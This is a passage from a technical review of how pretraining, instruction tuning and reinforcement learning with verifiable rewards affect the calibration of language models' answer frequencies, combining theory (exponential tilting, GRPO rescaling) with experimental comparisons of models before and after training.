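| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

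For the base models, the error is about 0.02 to 0.03 without reasoning and at least 0.20 with it. Each model answers the same problems with the same weights in both cases, so this is good evidence that reasoning causes the higher error.

The errors of 0.94 and 0.95 for tuned models answering in a phrase deserve less weight. An error that large requires confidence near 1 and accuracy near 0, which looks more like a formatting failure than ordinary overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues mention that some models, especially Qwen, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. They excluded such overlong responses, so the remaining ones may be unrepresentative.

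With reasoning, the tuned models have smaller errors than the base models in all three rows. But on this dataset, the base models tested are underconfident and the tuned models are overconfident, so a user who read 0.8 as a credence would trust a base model's answer too little and a tuned model's too much.

### Which kind of training does the damage

The theory covers any training that minimises log loss, including supervised fine-tuning on example replies. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one relatively more likely. As the theory predicts, the base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly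 miscalibrated. However, this evidence comes from a single line of models.

In their preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, they refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures".

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison between base and tuned models with six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They recorded the probability each model gave to each letter as an immediate answer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They gave the tuned models both the base model's plain prompt and the usual chat format, because the chat format alone might have caused the miscalibration.

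The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models with the plain prompt and 0.22 with the chat format, so the chat format accounts for only a small part of the increase. Tuning raised ECE for all six models. With the chat format, the increase was smallest for Llama 3.1 70B (from 0.06 to 0.11) and largest for Gemma 3 4B (from 0.06 to 0.42). These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so the base models were reasonably well calibrated even on lower-ranked answers, for which the theory doesn't predict calibration. The tuned models had been through several stages of training, and the stage that caused the increase can't be identified from this comparison.

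### Testing the condition directly

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether a model's ability to predict its own answers correlates with its calibration. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question in each of the three styles. They then trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to the network, to output final answers immediately, with the same frequencies as the original model. For the reasoning style, the adapter had to produce, without a trace, the answers the model would have reached by reasoning.

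The lowest log loss an adapter can achieve on this task is the semantic entropy of the original model's answers. An adapter's excess loss above this minimum, measured on 2,000 held-out questions, shows how far its predictions are from the distribution of those answers. There were fifteen adapters, one for each combination of five models and three styles. The configurations whose adapters had a small excess loss also had low calibration error.

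Most of the badly predicted configurations involved reasoning, so the correlation could reflect some other difference between reasoning and answering directly. The exception was the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences without a reasoning trace, which was also poorly calibrated. This result fits the proposed mechanism better than the simpler rule that reasoning harms calibration, but it is only one data point, from one model family and one dataset.

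### Right answers with weak pluralities

Base models become underconfident when they reason about mathematics, although the usual complaint about language models is overconfidence. On GSM8K, the most common answer is nearly always right but often has only a weak plurality. Incorrect traces tend to go wrong in different ways, so the correct answer wins the vote with a frequency far below the vote's accuracy, as in the case from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

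If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.45 on a set of questions and that answer is right on 98% of them, raising the probability to 0.98 would reduce its log loss by about 0.7 nats per question, some thirty times the reduction in the 70% and 60% case. Pretraining does not achieve this reduction, presumably because the skill it requires is hard to learn. The model would have to recognise, from the first line of a trace, which openings lead towards the answer that most of its traces would reach. A model that could do this would get the benefit of a majority vote from one trace.

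Sampling error can't explain the underconfidence, because it biases the top answer's frequency upwards. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, analyse this bias and a remedy, which is to choose the top answer from one set of samples and measure its frequency in another. The remedy has a downward bias, because the chosen answer may not be the model's most probable one. Their approximation implies that, when two answers share nearly all the probability and each set has 50 samples, the remedy is less biased than using a single set only if the two answers' probabilities are within about nine percentage points of each other. Both biases shrink as the number of samples grows.

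Weak pluralities depend on wrong answers being scattered, which isn't always the case. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that two small models were far less accurate on hard science questions than the agreement among their sampled answers implied. Even on the questions with the highest agreement, the top answer was right only 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model.

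Reasoning can make a post-trained model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. When wrong answers match this often, a wrong answer can win the vote with a large share of the samples.

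### Familiar questions and longer traces

The theorem implies calibration only on the kind of text the model was trained on. Pretraining data are so varied that ordinary trivia and school mathematics probably qualify, but a test of popular misconceptions does not. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. If 80% of the pages that discuss a question repeat the same myth, a model that predicts those pages well will answer with the myth about 80% of the time. Its answer frequency then reflects how often people write the myth, so it is a poor estimate of how likely the myth is to be true.

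The traces in these experiments were also short by current standards. The worked examples from GSM8K contain only a few lines of reasoning, whereas the small reasoning model in Mallappa's experiments generated over 2,000 tokens on similar problems. All the prompts included five examples, which show a base model what kind of answer to give, so the results may not carry over to questions asked without examples.

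Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, provide some evidence that long traces and further training do not worsen calibration, even though the theory covers neither. They sampled 100 traces per question from reasoning models in the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families and measured how often the model repeated an answer it had already given. This frequency had an average ECE of only 0.037 for nine models on two mathematics datasets, but 0.144 for six models on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions.

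The low ECE on mathematics may partly reflect easy problems, because a model that is nearly always right and gives the same answer in nearly every sample will have a low ECE. But answer frequency was still much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.135 on the same problems. Answer frequencies can evidently be well calibrated even where the theory gives no reason to expect it, but users then have to check this for each model and type of question.

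It is also unclear how much a base model's good calibration can help after later training. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, and reports an average ECE 42.9% lower than the best competing methods that need no answer key. But Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for their reasoning models.

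## Theory of correctness rewards and the distortion of answer frequencies

The argument that base models should have calibrated answer frequencies depends on pretraining minimising log loss. RLVR instead rewards correct final answers. Both kinds of training make right answers more likely, but when a model is unsure, the optimal answer frequencies differ between them.

### Best guesses and credences

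Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in answer B and 0.4 in answer C, and gives B in a fraction f of its runs. A run that ends in B has a 0.6 chance of earning the reward, and a run that ends in C has a 0.4 chance. The expected reward per run is

0.6f + 0.4(1 − f) = 0.4 + 0.2f

The expected reward increases linearly with f and is highest at f = 1, so the model, like the agent who earned a dollar per right answer, gets the most reward by giving only its best guess.

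Now suppose that training instead scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The expected score is

0.6 ln f + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The score's derivative, 0.6/f − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.6, where the score reaches its maximum of −0.67. The score is −0.98 at f = 0.9 and falls without limit as f approaches 1, because C still has a 40% chance of being right.

A proper scoring rule has its best expected value when the reported probability equals the credence. The log score and the Brier score are proper, but the correctness reward is not. It depends only on the answer the model gives, so the expected reward is linear in the answer frequencies: it is the sum of each answer's frequency times the model's credence in that answer. This sum is highest when the model always gives the answer with the highest credence, whether that credence is 0.9 or 0.3. If two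 answers tie for the highest credence, every split between them earns the same expected reward.

Credences are relevant even though the answer key fixes the reward on every training question, because a network has to respond in similar ways to questions it can't tell apart. A network that memorised the key would always be right and would have no use for credences. But suppose training includes 1,000 questions that the network can't tell apart, and one kind of answer is right on 600 of them. Always giving that kind of answer gets an average reward of 0.6, and the network will tend to treat a new question of the same sort in the same way.

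The rest of the theory assumes that this learned expected reward acts as the model's credence on unseen questions. This is reasonable when the new questions resemble the training questions, but less so when they differ, such as when users ask a model trained on school mathematics to forecast elections.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

Many versions of RLVR subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from, taken here to be a base model. Write π₀(a) for the base model's policy probability of answer a, π(a) for the trained model's, and c(a) for the expected reward of a. Training then maximises

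J(π) = Σ_a π(a)c(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy from the base policy. It is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight of the penalty is λ.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this problem with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which enforces the rule that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

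c(a) − λ[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1] + μ = 0

Solving for π(a), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into a single constant Z, gives

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(c(a)/λ) / Z

Training therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its expected reward, then rescales the probabilities. This is usually called an exponential tilt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

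For two answers whose base frequencies equal their credences, the formula reduces to

f/(1 − f) = c/(1 − c) × exp((2c − 1)/λ)

where c is the credence in the favoured answer and f is its frequency after training. The table gives f for three penalty weights.

| Credence = base frequency | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.988 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

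At λ = 0.05, a slight preference turns into near-unanimity. The answer frequencies keep the same order as the credences, but a small sample can easily hide this. Twenty samples would all agree 78% of the time when the credence is 0.6, and 99.7% of the time when it is 0.7. Near a credence of one half, the formula closely matches the curve that Smolin and Wilder fitted to models' decisions, with a steepness of 1 + 1/(2λ), which is 11 here.

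*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every action that starts with a non-zero probability still has one at the optimum, and presents this as protection against collapse. This protection is weak for anyone who estimates credences by sampling. With a credence of 0.7 in one answer and λ = 0.05, the other answer keeps a probability of about 0.00014, so it would appear about once in 7,000 runs.

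With more than two answers, the tilt can reverse the order of two questions, giving the favourite with the lower credence the higher frequency. A favourite's frequency depends on how far its credence is ahead of its rivals' credences, as well as how high it is. Suppose a model has credences of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on one question, and on another it has 0.40 for its favourite and 0.10 for each of six rivals. At λ = 0.05, the favourite with a credence of 0.50 ends up with a frequency of 0.75, and the favourite with a credence of 0.40 ends up with 0.996. Someone who chose to check the answer with the lower frequency would check the one that is more likely to be right.

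The tilt can improve calibration if the base model is underconfident. In the example from the theory of pretraining, the top answer has a base frequency of 0.45 but is right 98% of the time. If the expected reward reflects that accuracy, then at λ = 0.05 the frequency rises to nearly 1, and the gap between frequency and accuracy shrinks from 0.53 to 0.02. The same λ creates a gap of 0.39 on questions where base frequency and accuracy are both 0.6. This could help explain why, in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests of mathematical reasoning, Qwen3's tuned models were overconfident but still had smaller calibration errors than its underconfident base models.

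### Repeated updates and missing penalties

The tilt formula describes the result of a single optimisation with a fixed reward and a fixed reference model. Real training consists of many updates, and common algorithms also rescale the reward. One of the most widely used is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. For each question, GRPO samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

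If a fraction p of the outputs are correct, each correct output gets a score of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). These scores are 3 and −0.33 at p = 0.1, and 0.33 and −3 at p = 0.9, so rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect. The difference between the two scores is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which has a minimum of 2 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

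Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out how this rescaling affects a model's success probability over repeated rounds. The analysis keeps the KL penalty to the original model, leaves out the clipping that normally limits each update, and assumes that each round finds the exact optimum. Write logit x for ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The success probability after round n is then given by

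logit pₙ = logit p₀ + 1/(λ√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))

Here p₀ is the original model's success probability, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The added term is always positive, so the process can only settle at a value higher than p₀. Mroueh calls this success amplification, and notes that a success probability of 1 is almost always a possible end point.

The rescaling makes a large difference. Suppose p₀ = 0.3 and λ = 1. With the plain 0-or-1 reward, the tilt raises the success probability to 0.54, where it stays. With GRPO's rescaling, the probability rises to 0.79 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.86 after three, and it passes 0.99 in the ninth. As success becomes more common, the standard deviation shrinks, which increases the rescaled reward and pushes the probability higher. With a penalty twice as strong (λ = 2), the probability instead settles at 0.54.

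Mroueh also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using λ = 0.1. Its average success rate on test questions, measured with 50 samples each, rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate barely changed on questions that the model had never solved, as the theory predicts. But at λ = 0.1, the recursion predicts that almost every non-zero success rate will rise to nearly 1 in a single round. The theory therefore seems to predict the correct direction of change but greatly overstate its size, at least for a small model trained for one pass through the data.

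The choice of reference model matters as well. The later version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, published at ICML 2026, compares forms of GRPO that stay close to the original model with forms that mainly follow the most recent one. If each round of ordinary tilting penalises only the distance from the latest model, the exponential factors multiply. With unchanged expected rewards, n rounds give

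πₙ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(n·c(a)/λ)

Twenty rounds at λ = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at λ = 0.05. At λ = 1, a credence of 0.6 would give a frequency of 0.65 after one round and 0.988 after twenty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that tilt accumulates in the same way in diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images.

If developers drop the KL penalty, nothing in the objective stops the favoured answer's frequency from reaching 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes frequencies proportional to rewards, so expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would give frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4.

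Two other papers attribute more of the distortion to how training samples its data. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) studied GRPO without a KL penalty on questions with several correct outputs. The objective gives full reward to any split of probability among the correct outputs, but a more probable output is sampled more often and so gets more reinforcement. In their analysis, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct outputs is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, so a small lead grows at an increasing rate.

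An output eventually becomes so rare that training almost never samples it. With 16 samples per question, an output with probability 0.001 appears in only 1.6% of groups, so it can hardly recover. Lochab and colleagues confirmed this sequence in a toy problem with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability exactly. Even when all outputs started equally likely, a randomly determined one of the correct outputs came to dominate.

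d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, extend the analysis to groups of equivalent solutions, and likewise conclude that a 0-or-1 reward does not by itself favour concentration. This is compatible with blaming the objective, because the two explanations apply to different choices. If B has a higher expected reward than C, the objective favours always answering B. If both have the same expected reward, the objective is neutral and the training dynamics determine the outcome.

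For a mathematics problem with one right answer, concentration among correct outputs means the model repeats similar reasoning, but it need not change any answer's frequency. Concentration matters more for problems with several right answers, such as the graph-colouring problem with six valid solutions that d'Aliberti and colleagues use. A model could be nearly certain that each of the six is valid, and those credences would add up to almost 6. Answer frequencies must add up to 1, so they can't represent such credences even before training distorts them.

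### Why equally hard questions can end up with different frequencies

Two questions can be equally hard for a base model and still respond differently to training. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, explains how with a generalised tilt formula. In this version, training also raises the base model's probabilities to a power:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1/τ) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Here y is a complete output, including the reasoning trace, and r(y) is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. The number τ works like a temperature applied to whole outputs, so a value below 1 favours outputs that were already likely.

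Adding up the probabilities of the correct outputs and dividing by the total for the wrong ones gives the odds of success after training. Taking logarithms then gives Yang's identity:

logit q = (1/τ)·logit p + h + 1/λ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the base model's probability of answering the question correctly.
- q is the same probability after training.
- 1/τ is the power applied to the base probabilities.
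- 1/λ is the effect of the reward, which is the same for every question.
- h compares how concentrated the correct and wrong outputs are. It equals ln(M_C/M_W), where M_C = Σ(π₀(y)/p)^(1/τ) over the correct outputs and M_W = Σ(π₀(y)/(1 − p))^(1/τ) over the wrong ones.

When 1/τ is above 1, M_W equals 1 if the base model has only one possible wrong output, and decreases as its errors spread over more outputs. h is therefore higher when the errors are more scattered.

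A simple way to see the effect of h is to square the probabilities (1/τ = 2), leave out the reward term, and treat each answer as a single output. Suppose the correct answer has a base probability of 0.3. If a single wrong answer has the other 0.7, the correct answer's new probability is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 0.16

If seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, it is

0.3² / (0.3² + 7 × 0.1²) = 0.09/0.16 ≈ 0.56

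The base model is right 30% of the time on both questions, but squaring the probabilities halves its success rate on the question with one rival answer and nearly doubles it on the question with seven. In the identity, h is 0 for the first question and ln 7, or about 1.95, for the second. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power instead gives success rates of 3% and 92%. Higher powers make a single run behave more like a vote among many runs, which the most common answer wins whether or not it is right.

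The distortion of answer frequencies therefore can't depend only on how hard a question is for the base model, and Yang found that it differed between equally hard questions in trained models. A correction that lowers every frequency of 0.9 to the same number could be right on average and still badly wrong for particular kinds of question.

The identity has limits as an explanation, though. An ordinary KL penalty gives τ = 1, so M_C and M_W are both 1, h is 0, and every question's log-odds move by the same amount. An explicit bonus for outputs that the base model finds likely would make τ smaller than 1, while a bonus for high entropy would make it larger. Since RLVR does not normally reward likely outputs, a τ below 1 is perhaps best read as a rough summary of the feedback that Lochab and colleagues describe.

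The reward term can also overwhelm h. At λ = 0.05 it multiplies the odds of success by e^20, or nearly 500 million, so a correct answer would easily outnumber even a single common wrong answer. Concentrated errors are more dangerous on questions where the reward has little influence, such as unseen questions or training questions on which every sampled output fails. If the base model is right 1% of the time and training samples eight outputs, all eight fail with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%, leaving no correct output to reinforce.

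Finally, h depends on the concentration of complete outputs, which can differ from the concentration of answers. Yang interprets a strongly negative h as the sign of a single tempting wrong answer. But suppose there is only one wrong answer, and its probability of 0.7 is spread over 70 traces of 0.01 each, while the correct answer's 0.3 is spread over three traces of 0.1 each. Squaring the trace probabilities and renormalizing raises the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.81. A wrong answer that the model can reach in many ways is therefore less likely to be reinforced than its frequency suggests, at least if training sharpens the distribution over traces and not over answers.

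### Working back from frequencies to credences

If the simple tilt formula were exactly right, its distortion would be reversible. Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes the unknown constant Z, and taking logarithms gives

c(a) − c(b) = λ[ln(π*(a)/π*(b)) − ln(π₀(a)/π₀(b))]

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* links DPO to the same exponential form, and DPO uses similar algebra to express a reward in terms of a policy. Calculating credences this way requires λ and each answer's frequency before and after training. The calculation gives only the differences between credences, but if exactly one of the listed answers is right, the credences add up to 1, so the differences determine them all.

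In the earlier example of B and C, the base frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, and training at λ = 0.05 raises the frequency of B to 0.988. The log-odds of B rise from 0.41 to 4.41. Multiplying the increase of 4 by 0.05 gives a credence difference of 0.2, so the credences are 0.6 and 0.4.

When λ is small, sampling noise has little effect on this calculation, provided that both answers appear. If B comes up in 98 of 100 runs, the formula gives a credence of 0.59, and if it comes up in 99, the result is 0.60. But if B comes up in all 100, its estimated log-odds are infinite. Using the 95% bound from the section on sampling, the frequency could then be anywhere above 0.97, and the credence anywhere above about 0.58. Strong training produces unanimous samples on most questions, so the formula would often give only a lower bound.

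In practice, several of the formula's assumptions also fail. The inferred difference is proportional to λ, so using 0.1 instead of 0.05 in the example would give a credence of 0.70 instead of 0.60. Even the λ used in training may be the wrong value for the formula. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a nominal λ of 0.05 acts like 0.025 on a question with a success rate of 50%, and like 0.005 on one with a success rate of 99%. Resetting the reference model between rounds lowers the effective λ further. If developers used no penalty, there is no λ to put into the formula.

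The base model may not be available either. Companies often release only the final model, after several stages of training. An outsider who uses a different checkpoint as the reference will mistake any difference between that checkpoint and the true starting point for an effect of the reward.

Training may also stop well before the optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the tilted policy is the unique optimum, and that any other policy scores lower on the objective by exactly λ times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. When λ is small, a policy can therefore be almost optimal and still have quite different answer frequencies. In the running example, the optimal frequency of B is 0.988, but a policy that answers B with frequency 0.90 scores only 0.006 lower. The average reward of 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.015, so this difference would be hard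 to detect during training. Applying the inversion formula to that policy would give a credence of 0.54 instead of 0.60.

The inversion also assumes that the model chooses directly among final answers, whereas training acts on whole traces. This makes no difference at the exact optimum if the expected reward depends only on the answer. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) shows that tilting the distribution over whole sequences produces the corresponding tilt in the distribution over their end points. But to produce this tilt token by token, the network would need the kind of foresight that Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration requires, which is hard to have before a long trace.

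On an unseen question, the expected reward may also depend on how the trace reached its answer. Suppose half of the base model's traces for B are careful, with an expected reward of 0.7, and half are careless, with an expected reward of 0.5. The average is 0.6, but the exponential weights the careful traces much more heavily. At λ = 0.05, B's total probability grows as if all its traces had an expected reward of 0.67. An inversion based only on answer frequencies would therefore overstate the average credence in B, even with the right λ, the right base model and fully converged training.

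## Experiments that compare models before and after reinforcement learning

In theory, correctness rewards push answer frequencies towards 0 and 1, often well beyond what a model's credences would justify. But developers stop training long before the theoretical optimum, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments. The most direct approach is to sample the same questions many times from a model before and after RLVR, then compare the final answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three Mistral models doesn't establish the size of the effect for RLVR, because the last of those models was trained with DPO instead.

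### Answers concentrate as accuracy rises

*The Invisible Leash* compares five RLVR models with their starting models on five sets of mathematics problems. The researchers drew 32 samples per question from each model and computed the count-based entropy of the final answers. They also measured token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distribution along each output. The table gives averages over the five sets.

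| Starting model | RLVR model | Accuracy of single samples | Answer entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | ProRL | 54.5% → 65.4% | 1.30 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | AceReason | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | Skywork-OR1 | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.75 → 0.54 | 0.37 → 0.16 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B | AceReason | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.54 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.14 |
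| Qwen2.5 32B | DAPO | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1.61 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.29 |

Accuracy rose and answer entropy fell for every model on every set of problems. An entropy of 1.30 nats is equivalent to about 3.7 equally common answers, and 0.66 nats to about 1.9. Entropy fell most in Qwen2.5 32B, the only starting model in the table that is strictly a base model. The DeepSeek models had already been trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, so their answers may have been somewhat concentrated before this round of training.

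A model that learns to solve a problem should give the same answer more often, so lower answer entropy is not in itself a fault. Training can also raise entropy while improving the model. If the right answer goes from 10% to 50% of samples and all the other samples give the same wrong answer, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. The test for calibration is whether answer frequencies rose more than accuracy did.

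The published averages allow a partial check for overconfidence. The average frequency of a sampled answer to a question is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of the samples. This sum is at least e^−H, where H is the answer entropy, and the same bound holds when both quantities are averaged over many questions. On Minerva, one of the five sets, DAPO's answer entropy was 0.96, so its sampled answers had an average frequency of at least 38%, but only 32.5% of them were right. For the 14-billion-parameter AceReason model, the average frequency was at least 51% and the accuracy was 47.2%. Each answer counts towards its own frequency, which adds about two percentage points with 32 samples. After subtracting this, DAPO was overconfident on Minerva by at least about four points and AceReason by at least about two.

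For the starting models, the bound is below their accuracy on all five sets, so it can't show whether they were overconfident too. Part of the excess may come from unfinished outputs, which the researchers counted as one shared answer, "NA". The results give some evidence of overconfidence after RLVR on one hard set, but they don't measure how much of it the training caused.

### Token entropy can move the other way

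Token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO even as more of their traces reached the same answer. Someone who monitored only token entropy would have concluded that these models were becoming less certain. Output length doesn't explain the rise, because ProRL's outputs shrank from an average of 10,422 tokens to 6,479 while DAPO's grew from 1,426 to 4,989.

A detail of the training algorithm is a more likely explanation. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% relative to the model that generated the sample. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different limits. When the upper limit was raised to 28%, token entropy rose instead of falling as usual, because unlikely tokens could gain more probability. DAPO's algorithm includes this change, and ProRL's also sets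 the upper and lower limits separately. If this detail is the cause, keeping the wording of traces varied doesn't necessarily keep the answers varied.

Token entropy and answer entropy can also rank models differently. Skywork-OR1 and the smaller AceReason model started from the same checkpoint, and Skywork-OR1 ended with lower token entropy but higher answer entropy on all five sets.

### Equally hard problems with opposite outcomes

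Averages over a dataset can hide what happens to individual questions. Yang (*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, 2026) compared four RLVR models with their starting models on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with one of the main training sets. Each model answered every problem 128 times at temperature 0.6, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per output.

The generous token limit matters because the starting models write longer traces. On another set of 1,000 problems, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and 2.0% of ProRL's. Yang scored unfinished outputs as wrong, so a tight limit would have made the training look more effective than it was. Even with the longer limit, 7.8% of the starting model's outputs on the 1,060 problems were unfinished.

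Training can have very different effects on questions that look equally hard. The starting model solved each of two AIME competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. Sampling noise can't account for the difference. Fourteen successes are compatible with a success rate between about 0.07 and 0.18, and when Yang split ProRL's attempts into two halves of 64, it had solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and the second problem in neither.

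These two problems are an extreme case of a general pattern. If a problem's success rate after training depended only on its rate before, about 5% of problems would fall outside a 95% sampling band, but for ProRL 38% did. Yang found reproducible differences between equally hard problems in all 20 comparisons, including some on programming tasks and some with starting models from the Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. According to Yang's identity for the odds of success, such differences come from how concentrated the right and wrong outputs were before training.

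*The Invisible Leash* reports that success rates moved towards 0 and 1 on a leg-counting task from *Reasoning Gym*, a collection of generated puzzles. The starting model was right on 4% of questions with one attempt, and on 40% with 1,024 attempts at each. ProRL, the model after training, was right on 28% with one attempt, but only on 30% with 1,024. So ProRL solved some questions almost every time and never solved most of the others. A user who drew 20 samples from ProRL on one question would rarely find a right answer that appeared in only a minority of them.

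### Wrong answers that displace the right one

Yang calls a problem locked if the starting model solved it at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never did. Each of the two models with 1.5 billion parameters (ProRL and DeepScaleR) had 33 locked problems, 3.1% of the total. The two models with 7 billion parameters had 1.3% and 2.1%.

Some of these problems probably got onto the list by chance. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 128, a fresh batch of 128 attempts will contain no successes about 37% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. The starting model solved 27 problems exactly once. DeepScaleR then failed every attempt on 59% of them, and ProRL on 44%, which is only modestly above 37%. The strongest cases come from an earlier test of ProRL on other problems, in which Yang kept sampling answers to 22 locked problems until each had 4,352 attempts. Thirteen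 still had no successes.

More than 99% of outputs on locked problems finished normally with a readable answer, so the failures were not due to formatting or length. With the longer token limit, the most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of samples on locked problems, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that the trained model could still solve. In the earlier test of ProRL, the share was 88%, though half of the 1,000 problems came from a collection used for reinforcement learning. About half the time, the repeated answer was also the starting model's most common mistake.

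One problem shows how a model can keep such an answer despite good reasoning. The correct answer was 179/250, but the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 runs. The wrong answer ignores a small overlap between regions, so the two fractions differ by only 0.004. In its trace, the model found the overlap, then rejected the correction and returned to the simpler calculation.

An answer like this is the worst case for someone who reads frequencies as credences. Its frequency is 0.98, higher than that of many correct answers, so a program that accepts any answer above 0.9 would accept it. The starting model solved the problem at least occasionally, so its samples would have shown some disagreement. But with an average share of 51% to 58%, many locked problems still show plenty of disagreement after training, and the same program would refer them to a human. Yang's figures suggest that near-unanimous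 errors affect a small share of problems.

Yang also tested how early a trace becomes committed to the wrong answer. For nine persistently locked problems, Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct trace from the starting model and let it continue. ProRL never reached the right answer when the opening was 128 tokens or shorter. It did so in 6 of 256 runs with 2,048 tokens and in 44 of 256 with 4,096 tokens. Five of the nine problems remained unsolved even with 4,096 tokens. If the wrong answer had depended only on an unlucky first step, a correct opening should have led to the right answer more often.

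This persistence could mean that training strengthened the model's credence in the wrong answer, but RLVR can also raise an answer's frequency without changing the credence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a more direct test of credence than answer counts, such as offering the model bets on the same problems before and after training.

### Most hard problems did not get worse

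The locked problems do not show that RLVR generally makes hard questions harder. Average accuracy on the 1,060 problems rose from 60% to 68% for DeepScaleR and to 72% for ProRL. Of the 27 problems that the starting model had solved exactly once, those that remained solvable had a median success rate seven times as high after training. Counting only the problems with at least one success inflates this figure a little, but far too little to explain the sevenfold increase.

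Yang's statistical model of the whole set gives a similar result. When the model allows equally hard problems to respond differently to training, success rates on hard problems rise on average. A single curve from old to new success rates suggests that training lowers the lowest rates, but only because it is fitted to two very different groups of problems.

These improvements can also improve calibration by correcting the underconfidence of a weak plurality. The 105 successes out of 128 are a better guide to the truth than the earlier 14. But users can't tell from the trained model's frequencies which kind of problem they have, since both kinds now have a dominant answer.

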